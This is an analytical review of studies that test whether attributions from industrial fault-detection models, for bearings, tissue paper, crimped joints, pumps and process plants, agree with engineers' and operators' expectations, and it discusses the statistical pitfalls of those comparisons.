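Suppose 108 Hz gets 6 points, 216 Hz gets 2, and 24 other frequencies get 1 each. The IAS is 8/32, or 25%, which on its own would suggest that the model relied mostly on other frequencies. The ISNR is $10\log_{10}(40/24)$, or 2.2 decibels, and any value above zero means that the squared attributions add up to more inside $I$ than outside it. The ISNR is positive here because squaring gives more weight to the two largest attributions.

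Both scores discard signs, so a model that treated a peak at 108 Hz as a sign of good health would count as well aligned. Neither score corrects for chance agreement, which here depends on the part of the spectrum the model uses. Decker and colleagues put the BPFO and ten harmonics in $I$, with a margin of 2% on either side because real peaks stray from the calculated value, so the bands widen with frequency. For the example bearing, they cover under 1% of the whole spectrum but more than a fifth of the part below the last harmonic. An IAS of 20% would therefore be far above chance for a model whose attributions could fall anywhere in the spectrum, but no better than chance for one that merely favours low frequencies.

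### Three accurate networks on unfamiliar faults

The recordings came from Paderborn University, where researchers ran a test motor with six undamaged bearings, six with artificially damaged outer rings, and five whose outer rings had failed in accelerated lifetime tests. Decker and colleagues cut the recordings into quarter-second signals of 16,000 samples. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), a fully connected network (FCN) and a recurrent network (LSTM) to distinguish healthy bearings from artificially damaged ones at 1,500 turns a minute. The training set had 10,950 signals, about 52% of them faulty.

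They then made the task harder in two ways. The first test replaced the artificial faults with 4,059 signals from genuine ones. The second used 3,070 signals from healthy and genuinely damaged bearings at 900 turns a minute, a speed the networks had never encountered. For comparison, a simple classifier raised an alarm whenever the BPFO and its harmonics held more than a certain share of the energy in the envelope spectrum. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, and recall is the share of faults that set off an alarm:

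| | Training data: precision / recall | Genuine faults: precision / recall | New speed: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.992 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.956 | 0.994 / 0.581 |
| LSTM | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.814 | 0.996 / 0.524 |
| FCN | 0.980 / 0.996 | 0.958 / 0.639 | 0.487 / 0.462 |
| Envelope rule | 0.949 / 0.815 | 0.701 / 0.751 | 0.657 / 0.844 |

On the training data, hardly anything separates the three networks. With genuine faults, the FCN misses more than a third. At the new speed it is close to useless, since 45% of the signals are faulty and only 49% of its alarms are justified. (The envelope rule looks strong at the new speed partly because the researchers chose its threshold separately for each dataset, using the correct answers.)

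To measure alignment, they took, for each network, 200 signals from the training set and 200 from the new-speed set that the network had classified as faults. They computed attributions with LIME, Shapley values, and two methods that use the network's gradients. They also separated the training faults that the envelope rule could detect from those it missed. They plot the scores as bars and discuss their order rather than their values.

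On detectable faults, the CNN had clearly the highest alignment, followed by the LSTM and then the FCN. Recall on genuine faults followed the same order, at 0.956, 0.814 and 0.639. Alignment was much lower for all three networks on undetectable faults, where the ISNR was negative. At the new speed, alignment was low overall but still significantly higher for the CNN and LSTM than for the FCN. For example, the CNN recognised one genuine fault mainly from the spike at the BPFO, while the FCN gave weight to several unrelated peaks and missed the fault.

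This result is useful if it holds up, because the ranking on detectable faults used only training data, so a plant could have rejected the FCN before installing it. But the comparison has only three networks, and a random ranking would match the recall order one time in six. The narrow error bars don't reduce this uncertainty, because they describe variation between signals, not between networks. The ranking also fits recall better than precision, since the LSTM has slightly higher precision than the CNN on genuine faults.

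The ranking also has a simpler explanation. A fully connected network (FCN) has to learn to recognize a knock separately at each position in the signal, whereas a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. That probably makes the FCN worse at detecting rhythms and handling new recordings. An experienced developer might have predicted the order from the architectures alone. A stronger test would be to train many networks of the same architecture and check whether the better-aligned ones also cope better with genuine faults.

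The new-speed comparison has another problem, because each network's alignment was averaged over the signals it had classified as faults, and more than half of the FCN's alarms came from healthy bearings. Signals from healthy bearings have no fault peak at the BPFO for a network to use, so the FCN's low alignment at the new speed may partly reflect its false alarms.

### A reference without engineers

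This study used a formula as its expert reference and did not consult any engineers. It also separated detectable from undetectable faults by a threshold on the envelope spectrum, which Decker and colleagues call a crude approximation of what experts would do.

Two engineers may rank a pump's sensors differently, but they will calculate the same BPFO for the same bearing. The result also doesn't depend on how many signals have already been checked or whether someone has seen the model's answer first. The formula provides a reference for every signal with no extra work, which would be impractical with interviews.

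This limits the study to measuring agreement with the textbook. An engineer in a plant might inspect only the first three harmonics, or distrust a peak because a neighbouring machine produces one at the same frequency. Decker and colleagues mention that, in practice, experts combine envelope analysis with other techniques for bringing out a faint fault signal. A person might easily have spotted some faults that the threshold missed.

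The formula also assumes that the damage is at one spot. A dry bearing, which the engineer in the first section suspects in her pump, has no crack for the balls to strike, so the formula can't predict a frequency for it. Damage to a ball has a calculable frequency, but *Attention-embedded Quadratic Network (Qttention) for Effective and Interpretable Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2022) notes that it is hard to find in the envelope spectrum because the ball spins as it rolls. Decker and colleagues tested only outer-ring faults, for which the textbook formula works best.

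Low alignment isn't a defect when the fault's signature is missing. Decker and colleagues want a model to rely on the BPFO when it is visible and still catch faults that experts can't detect, which requires using something else. They therefore choose between models by alignment on detectable faults. For faults that experts can't detect, the attributions show that a network uses another method, but not whether that method is sound.

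### Can the translation create the agreement?

The attributions had to pass through the engineer's tool before anyone compared them with the frequencies the engineer looks for. This is worrying because that step alone can, to some extent, produce a good score.

Suppose a network measures only the total energy of the vibration, regardless of rhythm. The envelope of a cracked bearing has an average height of 2 and swings up and down by 1 at 108 Hz, so its energy is 4 from the steady level (2²) plus 0.5 from the swing (1²/2). Integrated Gradients, one of the four explainers, adds up each input's effect as the signal grows from silence to full strength, and it would divide this network's output in the same proportions. The 108 Hz component would receive 0.5 of the total 4.5, giving an IAS of 11%, even though the network would have made the same prediction if the knocks had come at 97 Hz.

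A small change in the method makes this much worse. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, list a version of the translation that sets aside the envelope's steady level along with the phase. If the steady level stays fixed in the example, the swing at 108 Hz is all that remains to explain, and the IAS for the same rhythm-deaf network rises to 100%. (Decker and colleagues scaled every signal to lie between −1 and 1, which removes plain loudness, but a network could still measure how spiky a signal is.)

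Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, prove a related result for a simple network with one convolutional filter and a pure tone as input. The attribution of the tone's frequency is $ab/\pi$, where $a$ is the tone's amplitude and $b$ is how strongly the filter amplifies that frequency. Only $b$ depends on the network, so a strong peak can receive high attribution even if the filter amplifies all frequencies equally.

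This changes how to read the gap between detectable and undetectable faults. Detectable faults are by definition those with a lot of energy at the BPFO, so we would expect almost any network to show higher alignment on them. The scores would drop on undetectable faults even if the networks worked in exactly the same way on both groups. The low scores therefore do not establish Decker and colleagues' inference that the networks use different characteristics for undetectable faults, though they may well do so.

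This objection applies less to the ranking of the three networks. All three recognised over 99% of the training faults, so they were scored on very similar signals, and a bias from the signals would have affected them about equally. The CNN's lead should therefore come from the network itself.

Three checks would help to show whether the attributions reflect the network or only the signal. The first is to compute the IAS for 97 Hz and its multiples, which have no physical meaning for this bearing. The second is to compute it for an untrained network, and the third is to remove the peak at 108 Hz and see whether the alarm stops. Decker and colleagues report none of these, but Kechris and colleagues ran a version of the third on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the 3% of frequencies with the highest attributions changed the estimate by 66 beats a minute on average,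 compared with 9 for randomly chosen frequencies. Translated attributions can therefore be faithful to the network, but they can also disagree with the expert. In one recording, where the estimate was off by 27 beats a minute, the attributions fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart.

Even so, Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen domain gives attribution maps that look clean but may mislead. The envelope spectrum carries this risk because it doesn't represent the frequency of the ringing itself. If a network recognises a fault by a resonance at 3,000 Hz, the map can still only attribute the prediction to envelope frequencies.

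Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, used a method that doesn't rely on translated attributions. They simulated some vibrations with knocks at the fault frequency and others with knocks at random rates, then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. If moving a real recording's activity in that direction raised its fault score, the network was sensitive to the fault frequency. The method requires that the network's activity separate the two kinds of vibration, which it did clearly in only two of five architectures (ResNet and DenseNet). For those two, the results on artificial Paderborn faults were inconclusive. The study neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding, but it shows that a reasonable test of a network's reasons may often not apply.

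### The pitch as well as the rhythm

*CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing information about pitch. The method measures the signal's energy at each pitch over time, then finds the rhythms at which that energy rises and falls. This produces a map of pitch against rhythm, and SHAP scores each point on it. A cracked outer ring might appear at a pitch of 3,400 Hz and a rhythm of 108 Hz.

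The first test of CS-SHAP used simulated signals, for which the right answer was known. Every signal, healthy or faulty, contained a component with a pitch of 1,500 Hz and a rhythm of 50 Hz, and each of two faults added a component of its own. The network reached 99.98% accuracy. CS-SHAP gave the shared component no contribution and credited each fault's component to the correct fault. The second result depends on the network, but the first is less impressive. SHAP compares a signal with other signals from the data, so a component that hardly varies gets almost no attribution from any network.

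The bearing in a public dataset from Case Western Reserve University was nearly identical to the one in the worked example, with a BPFO of 107.55 Hz at 30 turns a second. An outer-ring fault produced vibrations at two frequencies, 2,870 and 3,400 Hz, that pulsed at the BPFO. SHAP in the envelope spectrum, as Decker and colleagues had used it, showed that the BPFO mattered, but not at which of these two frequencies. CS-SHAP assigned more importance to the higher one. It also showed that the network classified a bearing as healthy partly because certain fault components were absent, which is how an engineer would rule out a fault.

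The reference is weaker here than in the 2023 paper, though. Apart from the known fault frequencies, the researchers read the expected components off the same maps they used for the attributions. They compared the two by eye and computed no alignment score. They acknowledge that this kind of validation often lacks an objective ground truth and depends on human judgement. Such a reference can easily be wrong. For example, they label a strong 360 Hz peak in the healthy recording as the number of balls times the shaft speed, and give the number of balls as 12. But the outer- and inner-ring frequencies always add up to that product, and theirs add up to 270 Hz, which means nine balls. The network may well use the 360 Hz peak, but the researchers have mislabelled it.

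Chen and colleagues also ran three networks on one outer-ring fault. A ResNet and a Transformer both gave the correct answer with 100% confidence. The ResNet's attributions showed both expected components clearly, but the Transformer's showed one of them only weakly. A simpler network, with 69% confidence, attributed almost nothing to one component. This resembles the earlier pattern, but it comes from a single recording, and nobody tested the networks at a new speed to see whether the ResNet would perform better.

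The finer map takes much more computation because SHAP has to score many more inputs. SHEP reduces this by testing each input only twice, once by removing it from the full signal and once by adding it to an empty one. It can also group neighbouring frequencies into patches, but this is risky when comparing attributions with fault frequencies. For a BPFO of 108 Hz, the 2% margin is only about 2 Hz either way, so a patch 20 Hz wide would mix the BPFO with frequencies unrelated to the fault.

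### Other speeds and other machines

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DENet, a network that diagnoses a fault and separately predicts the fault frequency. Instead of using attributions, an engineer can compare the predicted frequency with the one given by the formula. A large gap between them suggests that the diagnosis is wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the gap separated wrong diagnoses from right ones with a score of 0.970 on Paderborn data and 0.871 on a dataset that mixes three shaft speeds. The network's ordinary confidence scored higher on both (0.983 and 0.969), although the gap still carried some information among the diagnoses the network was most confident about.

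The mixed-speed figure is more informative. At a single speed, each fault has a single frequency, and a network can learn to output that frequency once it has recognised the fault. Chen and colleagues leave the Case Western data out of this evaluation for that reason. Their Paderborn data also has a single speed, although they stretched and compressed the training signals in time to discourage the network from learning this shortcut. It is also unclear whether the predicted frequency explains the diagnosis. When they fed random numbers to the part of the network that predicts the frequency, the diagnoses stayed largely intact, so an engineer may be checking a frequency that is correct for the bearing but played no part in the diagnosis.

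Gearboxes have known frequencies too, such as the rate at which the teeth meet. The CS-SHAP paper tested a helical gearbox with worn, pitted and cracked gears, where the teeth met 630 times a second. Wear and pitting both produced vibration at twice that rate, 1,260 Hz. SHAP on the plain frequency spectrum gave that frequency both positive and negative contributions to the same fault, while CS-SHAP separated the two faults by their rhythms. As with the bearing, the researchers first had to identify each fault's vibration components from the recordings.

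A high-voltage circuit breaker doesn't rotate, so its faults have no frequency set by rotation speed. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) compares recordings of healthy and faulty breakers, in which a stiffer spring makes the vibration die away sooner and a worn damper makes it stronger. Hiding the parts of the signal with the highest attributions affected the model more than hiding random parts, which is evidence that the attributions were faithful to the model. It is harder to tell whether they match an expert's reasons, because "dies away sooner" gives no specific value to check against, and someone who knows circuit breakers would have to judge how much sooner indicates a fault.

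## Factory quality and pump failures: engineers asked before or after seeing the explanation

Most factory faults have no formula like the one for a cracked bearing ring, so the expert reference has to come from engineers. Researchers can ask them which inputs should matter and then compare the attributions with that list, or show them the attributions and ask whether they make sense.

The same engineer can give opposite answers before and after seeing the explanation. She might leave motor current off her own list of important features, yet approve a high attribution for it because a dragging bearing makes the motor work harder.

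### A list of expectations for tissue paper

Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi (2025), in *Matching the Expert's Knowledge via a Counterfactual-Based Feature Importance Measure*, compared attributions with a list of expectations. Their data came from Koerber Tissue, which makes machines for manufacturing tissue paper and partly funded the work. They trained a neural network to predict from the raw paper and the machine settings whether the finished product's bulk would be low, medium or high, and did the same for its resistance, meaning its strength. Removing the emptiest rows and columns left just over 650 tests, with 15 inputs for bulk and 17 for resistance. They filled the remaining gaps with typical values from similar tests.

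Experts on the production process met with analysts of the machines' data. Their task was to agree on how informative each input should be, using three levels:

| Expected importance | For bulk | For resistance |
|---|---|---|
| High | Product type, number of layers, structured or regular paper | The same three |
| Medium | Paper weight, both roll patterns, method of joining the layers, embosser model, rewinder model | Paper weight, both roll patterns, raw strength in both directions, ratio of the two strengths |
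| Low | Raw strength in both directions, ratio of the two, stretch in both directions, hardness of the top roll | Stretch in both directions, thickness, hardness of both rolls, method of joining, embosser model, rewinder model |

Alfeo and colleagues don't say how many people took part. The group had to agree on one list, so there is also no record of how much its members differed. The analysts may have known which columns predicted bulk in the company's past data. If so, the list partly summarises the data the network learned from, which would make it easier for the network's attributions to agree with the list.

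The explainer they wanted to test is called the Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio (BoCSoR). It looks for inputs that can change the model's answer on their own, in four steps:

1. Take the cases in one class that lie closest to a case in another class (the closest 10% or 20%).
2. From each of these, move in small steps towards its 10 or 20 nearest neighbours in the other class, and find the closest point at which the model's answer changes. This point is a counterfactual, a slightly altered case that gets a different answer.
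3. Put the original value of one input back into the counterfactual. If that alone restores the original answer, the input gets a point. Repeat for every input.
4. Rank the inputs by how often they get a point.

For example, a pump might count as healthy at a vibration of 4 mm/s and a bearing temperature of 60°C, while the model would raise an alarm at 5 mm/s and 66°C. If lowering the vibration to 4 cancels the alarm but lowering the temperature to 60 doesn't, only vibration gets a point. But if either reading alone were enough to keep the alarm on, restoring just one would change nothing, and neither would get a point even though an engineer would call both important.

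Alfeo and colleagues compared BoCSoR's rankings with those of SHAP and three other importance measures on five public datasets. The similarity between BoCSoR's and SHAP's rankings was between 0.82 and 0.96, on a score that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. BoCSoR was also much faster, taking half a second on one dataset where SHAP took 73 seconds with the same number of cases. They compared only these two methods with the experts' list.

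For that comparison, Alfeo and colleagues turned each explainer's ranking of the inputs into levels. The experts had rated three inputs as high for bulk, six as medium and six as low, so an explainer's top three inputs counted as high, its next six as medium and the rest as low. The score is the share of inputs with the right level. For resistance, BoCSoR agreed with the experts better than SHAP for all three classes of product. For bulk, BoCSoR did better for two classes and SHAP for the third. Alfeo and colleagues show the scores in a chart and discuss only their order.

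They give no chance level, but the list is enough to calculate that a random ranking would get 36% of the levels right for bulk and 38% for resistance. A baseline that uses only the type of input is more worrying. All six inputs that the experts rated low for bulk are numerical measurements, while seven of the nine they rated higher are categories or yes/no inputs. An explainer that always ranked those seven above the numerical inputs, and otherwise ranked at random, would get 56% right on average without using the network at all.

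BoCSoR could be biased towards categories. It codes each category as columns of zeros and ones and scales every number to between 0 and 1. Switching to another product type moves a column by a full unit, while the weights of two similar papers might differ by only 0.05, so restoring the original category usually undoes a larger change than restoring the original number. Alfeo and colleagues warn that this coding may not suit their method, because a point halfway between two categories may not correspond to any real product. It is unclear whether the bias explains BoCSoR's lead over SHAP, since SHAP may favour categories too.

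### Choosing the explainer that agrees

Alfeo and colleagues conclude that BoCSoR gives "more accurate feature importance" than SHAP in most configurations they tested. They argue that without a ground truth, nobody can tell whether an explainer overestimates or underestimates an input's importance, and they use the experts' list as one.

The experts' list describes tissue paper, while the explainer is supposed to describe a network. An explainer that agrees more closely with the list is more accurate only if the network relies on the same inputs as the experts. Alfeo and colleagues want explanations so that experts can validate the model, which means that nobody knows yet whether it relies on those inputs.

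Suppose the network has learned to rely on roll hardness, which the experts rated low, because the factory happened to test its thickest products with soft rolls. A faithful explainer would put hardness first. Another explainer might favour product type for any network:

| | Network relies on product type | Network relies on roll hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explainer | Agrees with the experts | Disagrees with the experts |
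| Explainer that favours product type | Agrees with the experts | Agrees with the experts |

Someone who chose the explainer that agreed more with the engineers would pick the second one whenever the network relied on roll hardness. The engineers would then see a reassuring list and install a network that fails as soon as the factory changes its rolls.

Trying several explainers also raises the best score by chance. In the example with eight sensors, a random list shares at least two of the engineer's top three sensors 29% of the time. With five independent random lists, at least one does 81% of the time. Real explainers give similar lists, so the effect would be smaller, but reporting only the best one would still exaggerate the model's agreement with the experts.

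Alfeo and colleagues face the same ambiguity in interpreting their results. Agreement was lower for resistance than for bulk, and they attribute this partly to the network, which was also less accurate on resistance (an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.71 against 0.82). They attribute the gap between BoCSoR and SHAP to the explainers. Both readings may be right, but a single agreement score can't distinguish a bad explainer from a network that bases its predictions on unusual features.

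The solution is to choose the explainer by a test that doesn't involve the experts' list, such as erasing high-scoring inputs. Amin (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, preferred SHAP to LIME for a gas-turbine model because LIME ranked the inputs inconsistently when run again on the same case. A stable explainer can still be wrong about the model, but choosing by stability doesn't favour explainers that match engineers' expectations. Agreement with a list would be a fair criterion for a model whose workings are already known. Alfeo and colleagues consider artificial data and transparent models for this purpose, but object that these may introduce their own biases.

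### Two process experts and a force curve

Crimping joins a wire to a metal terminal by bending the terminal's sides around the strands and squeezing. Measuring how well the joint holds destroys it, so factories instead record the force during each crimp and compare the curve with a reference. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, recorded 1,617 such curves. About half came from good joints. For the rest, they deliberately cut off one to three strands or trapped some of the wire's insulation in the joint.

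They reduced each curve to 500 points and trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that classifies by majority vote. It classified 95.9% of 324 test curves correctly. Six of its 13 errors were good joints that it flagged as faulty, and four were faulty joints that it passed. The factory-style monitoring system had also missed those four. In the other three errors, the forest confused one fault with the other.

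SHAP gives each of the 500 points its own score, which doesn't help an operator. In one example, the nine most important points scored between 0.01 and 0.02 each, while the other 491 added up to 0.66. Hofmann and colleagues therefore divided the curve into four phases that crimping specialists already use: the tool centres the terminal, rolls the sides in, compresses the strands and springs back. They averaged the SHAP scores within each phase and coloured the curve by those averages.

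For the expert reference, they independently asked two process experts about curves labelled with a fault. The question was "Which of the four curve phases most clearly indicates this quality class", with a request to describe what happens physically. The experts also rated every phase from 0 (no impact) to 3 (significant impact). The table sets their ratings beside the SHAP scores. The totals are the averages multiplied by the number of points in each phase:

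| | Centring | Rolling in | Compression | Springback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing strands: experts 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
| Missing strands: average SHAP score, in thousandths | 0.83 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 0.27 |
| Missing strands: total SHAP score | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Trapped insulation: experts 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Trapped insulation: average SHAP score, in thousandths | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.71 | 0.42 |
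| Trapped insulation: total SHAP score | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Hofmann and colleagues report that the experts rated plain curves and the researchers compared those ratings with the coloured curves, although the paper describes this as an evaluation of the coloured curves themselves. Using plain curves is a strength because the colours couldn't influence the ratings. The study resembles the tissue-paper list, except that the experts judged particular faults and gave their ratings separately.

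Whether the forest agreed with the experts depends on whether SHAP scores are averaged or summed over each phase's points, a step that no expert saw. For missing strands, rolling in has the highest average score, but the experts rated it 0 and 1. Compression, with 195 points to rolling in's 75, has the highest total, and both experts rated it 3. The total seems the more natural measure of a phase's contribution because SHAP scores add up to the prediction. For trapped insulation, however, using totals makes the agreement worse, because springback then matters about as much as rolling in, although both experts rated springback 0.

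The researchers compared one coloured curve for each fault with the experts' explanations, without using the averages or totals, and concluded that the explanations agreed overall. Compression had the strongest colour on both curves, so an explainer that always highlighted compression, where the force rises most, would also have been judged to agree with the experts.

Hofmann and colleagues also explained each mismatch. Both curves showed some colour for springback, and they suggest that the model may have found "additional interdependencies" that a person would miss. For trapped insulation, the forest's attribution was concentrated on compression, while one expert preferred rolling in. They say this is because the effect falls on the border between the two phases. This second explanation is reasonable, and the experts differed over those phases. But if a match confirms the model and a mismatch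 shows that it found something the experts missed, no result could have counted against it.

In a stricter perturbation test, Hofmann and colleagues blanked out or removed one or more phases and retrained the forest each time, for 42 forests in all. Without compression, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 86.1%. Without any other single phase, it stayed at about 95%, and with compression alone it was 90% to 92%. Compression carries most of the information, as the experts said it did for missing strands.

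However, a retrained forest can learn to use whatever phases are left, so its accuracy shows which phases contain useful information, not which ones the original forest relied on. Accuracy was 95.4% without rolling in and also 95.4% without springback, even though the original forest's average SHAP score for missing strands was seven times higher for rolling in than for springback. The test can't show whether the original forest relied on rolling in for evidence that compression also contains, or whether the SHAP scores are misleading.

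### Pump laws in place of pump engineers

Amin's pump study was meant to give engineers explanations they could read without training in machine learning. The model predicts the position of the thrust bearing in pumps that supply feed water in a power plant. This bearing holds the shaft in place lengthwise and wears as it moves. The inputs are the current and previous flow and head (the pressure the pump adds), and the bearing's previous position. A linear regression accounted for 99% of the variation, both in normal operation and during refuelling, when the pump runs further from its best efficiency.

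SHAP ranked the bearing's previous position first in both conditions. An engineer would find this sensible, since a bearing is usually close to where it was a moment ago. But it also means the model may be accurate mainly because it repeats the last reading. If so, its accuracy is little evidence of how flow and head cause wear.

A program can turn attributions into text by checking whether each input's score is positive or negative and whether the reading is above or below its average. It can then report, for example, that a low reading reduced the prediction. Amin's own discussion of the charts shows why engineers need this help. Across the dataset, a higher previous position raised the predicted position. But Amin concludes from a single reading, where the previous position had a negative score, that raising it would lower the prediction. These statements can't both be true, because each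 input in a linear regression always works in the same direction. The negative score more likely means that the previous position was below average at that moment.

The visual version marks readings on a chart of flow against head, which pump engineers already use. The program adds up the SHAP scores for each reading and colours it red if the sum is positive, green if it is negative and cyan if it is exactly zero. That sum equals the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so the colour shows whether the model predicts more bearing movement than average, but not how much each input contributed. Two models that made the same predictions for completely different reasons would produce the same chart, so an engineer who approved it would be approving the predictions rather than the reasons behind them.

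No engineers were asked for their own explanations, either before or after seeing the model's. Amin reports that specialists in this field are "few, widely dispersed, and typically unable to commit time", and used the pump affinity laws instead. Under these laws, a pump's flow rises in proportion to its speed, its head with the square of the speed, and its power with the cube. At 10% more speed, a pump delivers 10% more flow and 21% more head, and draws 33% more power.

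Amin calculated the change in power between consecutive readings and coloured a reading red if the change was above average and green if it was below. These colours matched the SHAP colours for 71.2% of readings, which Amin calls moderate-to-high agreement. The laws describe how a pump's behaviour changes with speed if its efficiency stays the same. Unlike the bearing-fault formula, they don't identify a fault, so a sharp rise in power may only mean that somebody increased the pump's speed.

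The 71.2% figure also can't be compared with chance, because Amin doesn't report how many readings had each colour. If each method coloured 80% of the readings green, they would match 68% of the time even if their colours were unrelated. If each coloured half of them green, the chance level would be 50%, and 71.2% would be much more impressive.

As a check, Amin ran a similar comparison on the classic iris flower dataset, using published petal ranges for each species, and found 97% agreement on 30 test flowers. Amin attributes the lower figure on pumps to noisy industrial data and the limits of SHAP. The flower test was also easier to pass because the ranges for two of the three species overlap. A petal 4.5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide fits both, so the rule could support either answer. Amin proposes working directly with domain experts next.

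### Alignment with experts whom nobody asked

In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (*Sensors*, 2026), Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues make a stronger claim with less evidence. They trained one model to recognise defective metal castings, another to locate flaws on steel sheets and a third to detect unusual machine sounds. For the castings, they write that the highlighted regions closely matched defect zones "identified by domain experts".

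Their account of the methods and results doesn't mention any expert marking a casting or looking at an explanation. The zones couldn't have come from the dataset as they describe it either, because its 7,348 images of pump impellers are labelled only as defective or sound, and a label for a whole image doesn't show where the defect is. The authors, who built the system, evidently judged for themselves that the highlighted regions fell on blowholes and cracks. They may well be right, since many such defects are easy to see.

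The steel sheet images came with boxes drawn around each flaw. Ahangar and colleagues used the boxes to score the model's predictions (the average overlap was about 0.44, where 1 is perfect), but they compared the explanations with the boxes only by eye. They could have scored the explanations with little extra work, for example by calculating the share of attribution inside each box.

The sound model shows how easily people can find support for an explanation after seeing it. The researchers had chosen its seven inputs, such as loudness and measures of pitch and tone, because people can hear differences in them. SHAP ranked loudness and average pitch highest, and the researchers note that this fits physical intuition, because faulty machines vibrate more and sound different. Nearly any other order of the seven would also fit. They also suggested bearing wear, imbalance or a misaligned shaft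 as possible causes of the abnormal sound in one recording. The recordings are labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", so nobody could check these suggestions.

### How much an engineer's approval is worth

Engineers would be better judges of a model's explanations than the people who built it, but they could rationalise in the same way. Designers usually give a model only inputs that might plausibly matter, so an engineer who knows the machine can connect most inputs to most faults, and the more she knows, the more connections she can find. Having her list the inputs she expects to matter before she sees the explanation avoids this, because she can't tailor her reasons to fit it.

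The value of an engineer's approval depends on how often she would also approve a bad model's explanations. Suppose she accepts 95% of the explanations from sound models and 80% of those from models that rely on a proxy. If a model is equally likely to be either, her approval raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to only 54%, while her rejection lowers it to 20%. These rates are invented, and none of the studies above measured them. One could estimate them by slipping shuffled attributions among the real ones.

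Review after the fact is therefore much better at finding faults than at certifying that there are none, and its ability to find them is the best argument for it. Ahangar and colleagues found that their steel model sometimes gave weight to reflections on glossy sheets. An engineer listing the signs of a scratch would hardly think to rule out reflections, but she would recognise the problem on seeing the picture. The dermatologist who lost confidence in the melanoma model also did so after seeing what it relied on. In Amin's study, a pump engineer would probably have objected to the claim that a bearing further out of place lowers the prediction.

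Reviewing explanations is also quick, and one engineer might get through a handful in half an hour. Writing down domain knowledge takes more work, which Alfeo and colleagues say is why researchers rarely test explanations against it. Their own list took a meeting of several people to settle 15 to 17 inputs for each of two outcomes. An engineer with a little more time can do both, as long as she writes her list before seeing the explanations.

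## Control rooms and process plants: what operators make of attributions

Control-room operators routinely predict what a plant will do next, so researchers can ask them to predict a model's output as well. The researchers show an operator the model's explanation, hide its forecast and ask what the forecast was.

### Fourteen operators and a hidden forecast

Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* with 14 operators, eight from copper mining and six from pulp production. One model forecast the copper concentration in the mine's flotation process, which uses air bubbles to separate copper minerals from ground rock. Another forecast the pulp mill's Kappa value, which measures how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) is left after cooking.

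Both models were Temporal Fusion Transformers, neural networks for forecasting that give every input a weight as part of the calculation. The operators saw these weights on a dashboard, along with the forecast, a record of its past precision and plots of the sensor readings. For safety, the sessions took place outside the control room.

The researchers used three measures. For the first, subjective comparison, they showed the explanations one at a time while the operator described them aloud, then asked the operator to compare them. Operators who knew little about AI had trouble saying what the table of weights showed. Other operators used it to choose which sensors to look at first.

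The second measure was forward simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output from its explanation. The researchers covered a new forecast with a piece of paper. The operator pointed to where the line would run and said by how many units it would rise or fall. Only two of seven pulp operators and two of six mining operators relied on the explanations. The others read the sensors they use every day and predicted the process as usual. (These group sizes don't match the six pulp and eight mining operators reported elsewhere in the paper, so the counts are approximate.)

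For the third measure, subjective satisfaction, the operators answered interview questions throughout and filled in a five-point questionnaire at the end. The interviews revealed that all eight mining operators had struggled with the hidden forecast because the dashboard lacked sensors they normally check. Brorsson and colleagues report neither the questionnaire scores nor how close the guesses came, because they aimed to find out what each measure can reveal. The study is therefore better evidence about how operators approach an explanation than about whether these explanations worked.

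### Predicting the model without sharing its reasons

Suppose the Kappa value has climbed from 30 to 31 and the model forecasts 33. The model gives most weight to recent Kappa values and roughly extends the trend. The operator sees that the cooking temperature fell three hours ago and knows that a cooler cook leaves more lignin in the pulp, so she also says 33. She has predicted the model's output correctly, but she thinks temperature is the reason and would have given the same answer without the explanation.

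Now suppose a colleague has already corrected the temperature. The operator expects Kappa to return to 30, but the model still forecasts 33. If she is asked for the model's forecast and answers 30, she has predicted what the plant will do instead. If she understands that the model extends trends, she can answer 33 and still think the forecast is wrong. Forward simulatability can therefore show that she understands the model, but not that she agrees with the basis for its forecast.

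A good model makes this problem worse. Suppose a forecast is either "up" or "down", and the operator and the model are each right about the plant 90% of the time, with independent errors. They will give the same answer in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, even if the operator never looks at the explanation. Brorsson and colleagues recommend balancing the hidden forecasts between correct and incorrect ones. An operator who only predicts the plant would then match 90% of the correct forecasts and 10% of the incorrect ones, or 50% overall, the same as guessing at random.

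A failure is ambiguous too. The weights in this kind of network are never negative, so they show which sensors matter but not whether a sensor raises or lowers the forecast. An operator who agreed with every weight would still have to work out the direction from the sensor plots. The researchers suggest that operators fell back on familiar strategies because they didn't understand the explanations well or because the task resembled their daily work, but doing so may also have been sensible because the weights didn't show direction.

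### What "important" meant to the operators

Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed the interviews with the same operators. Those who knew less about AI commonly took an important input to be a cause of the forecast change, which left pulp operators wondering why Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. A slowly changing value, like the bearing position in Amin's pump model, is a good predictor of itself, but operators would not say that it caused its own change.

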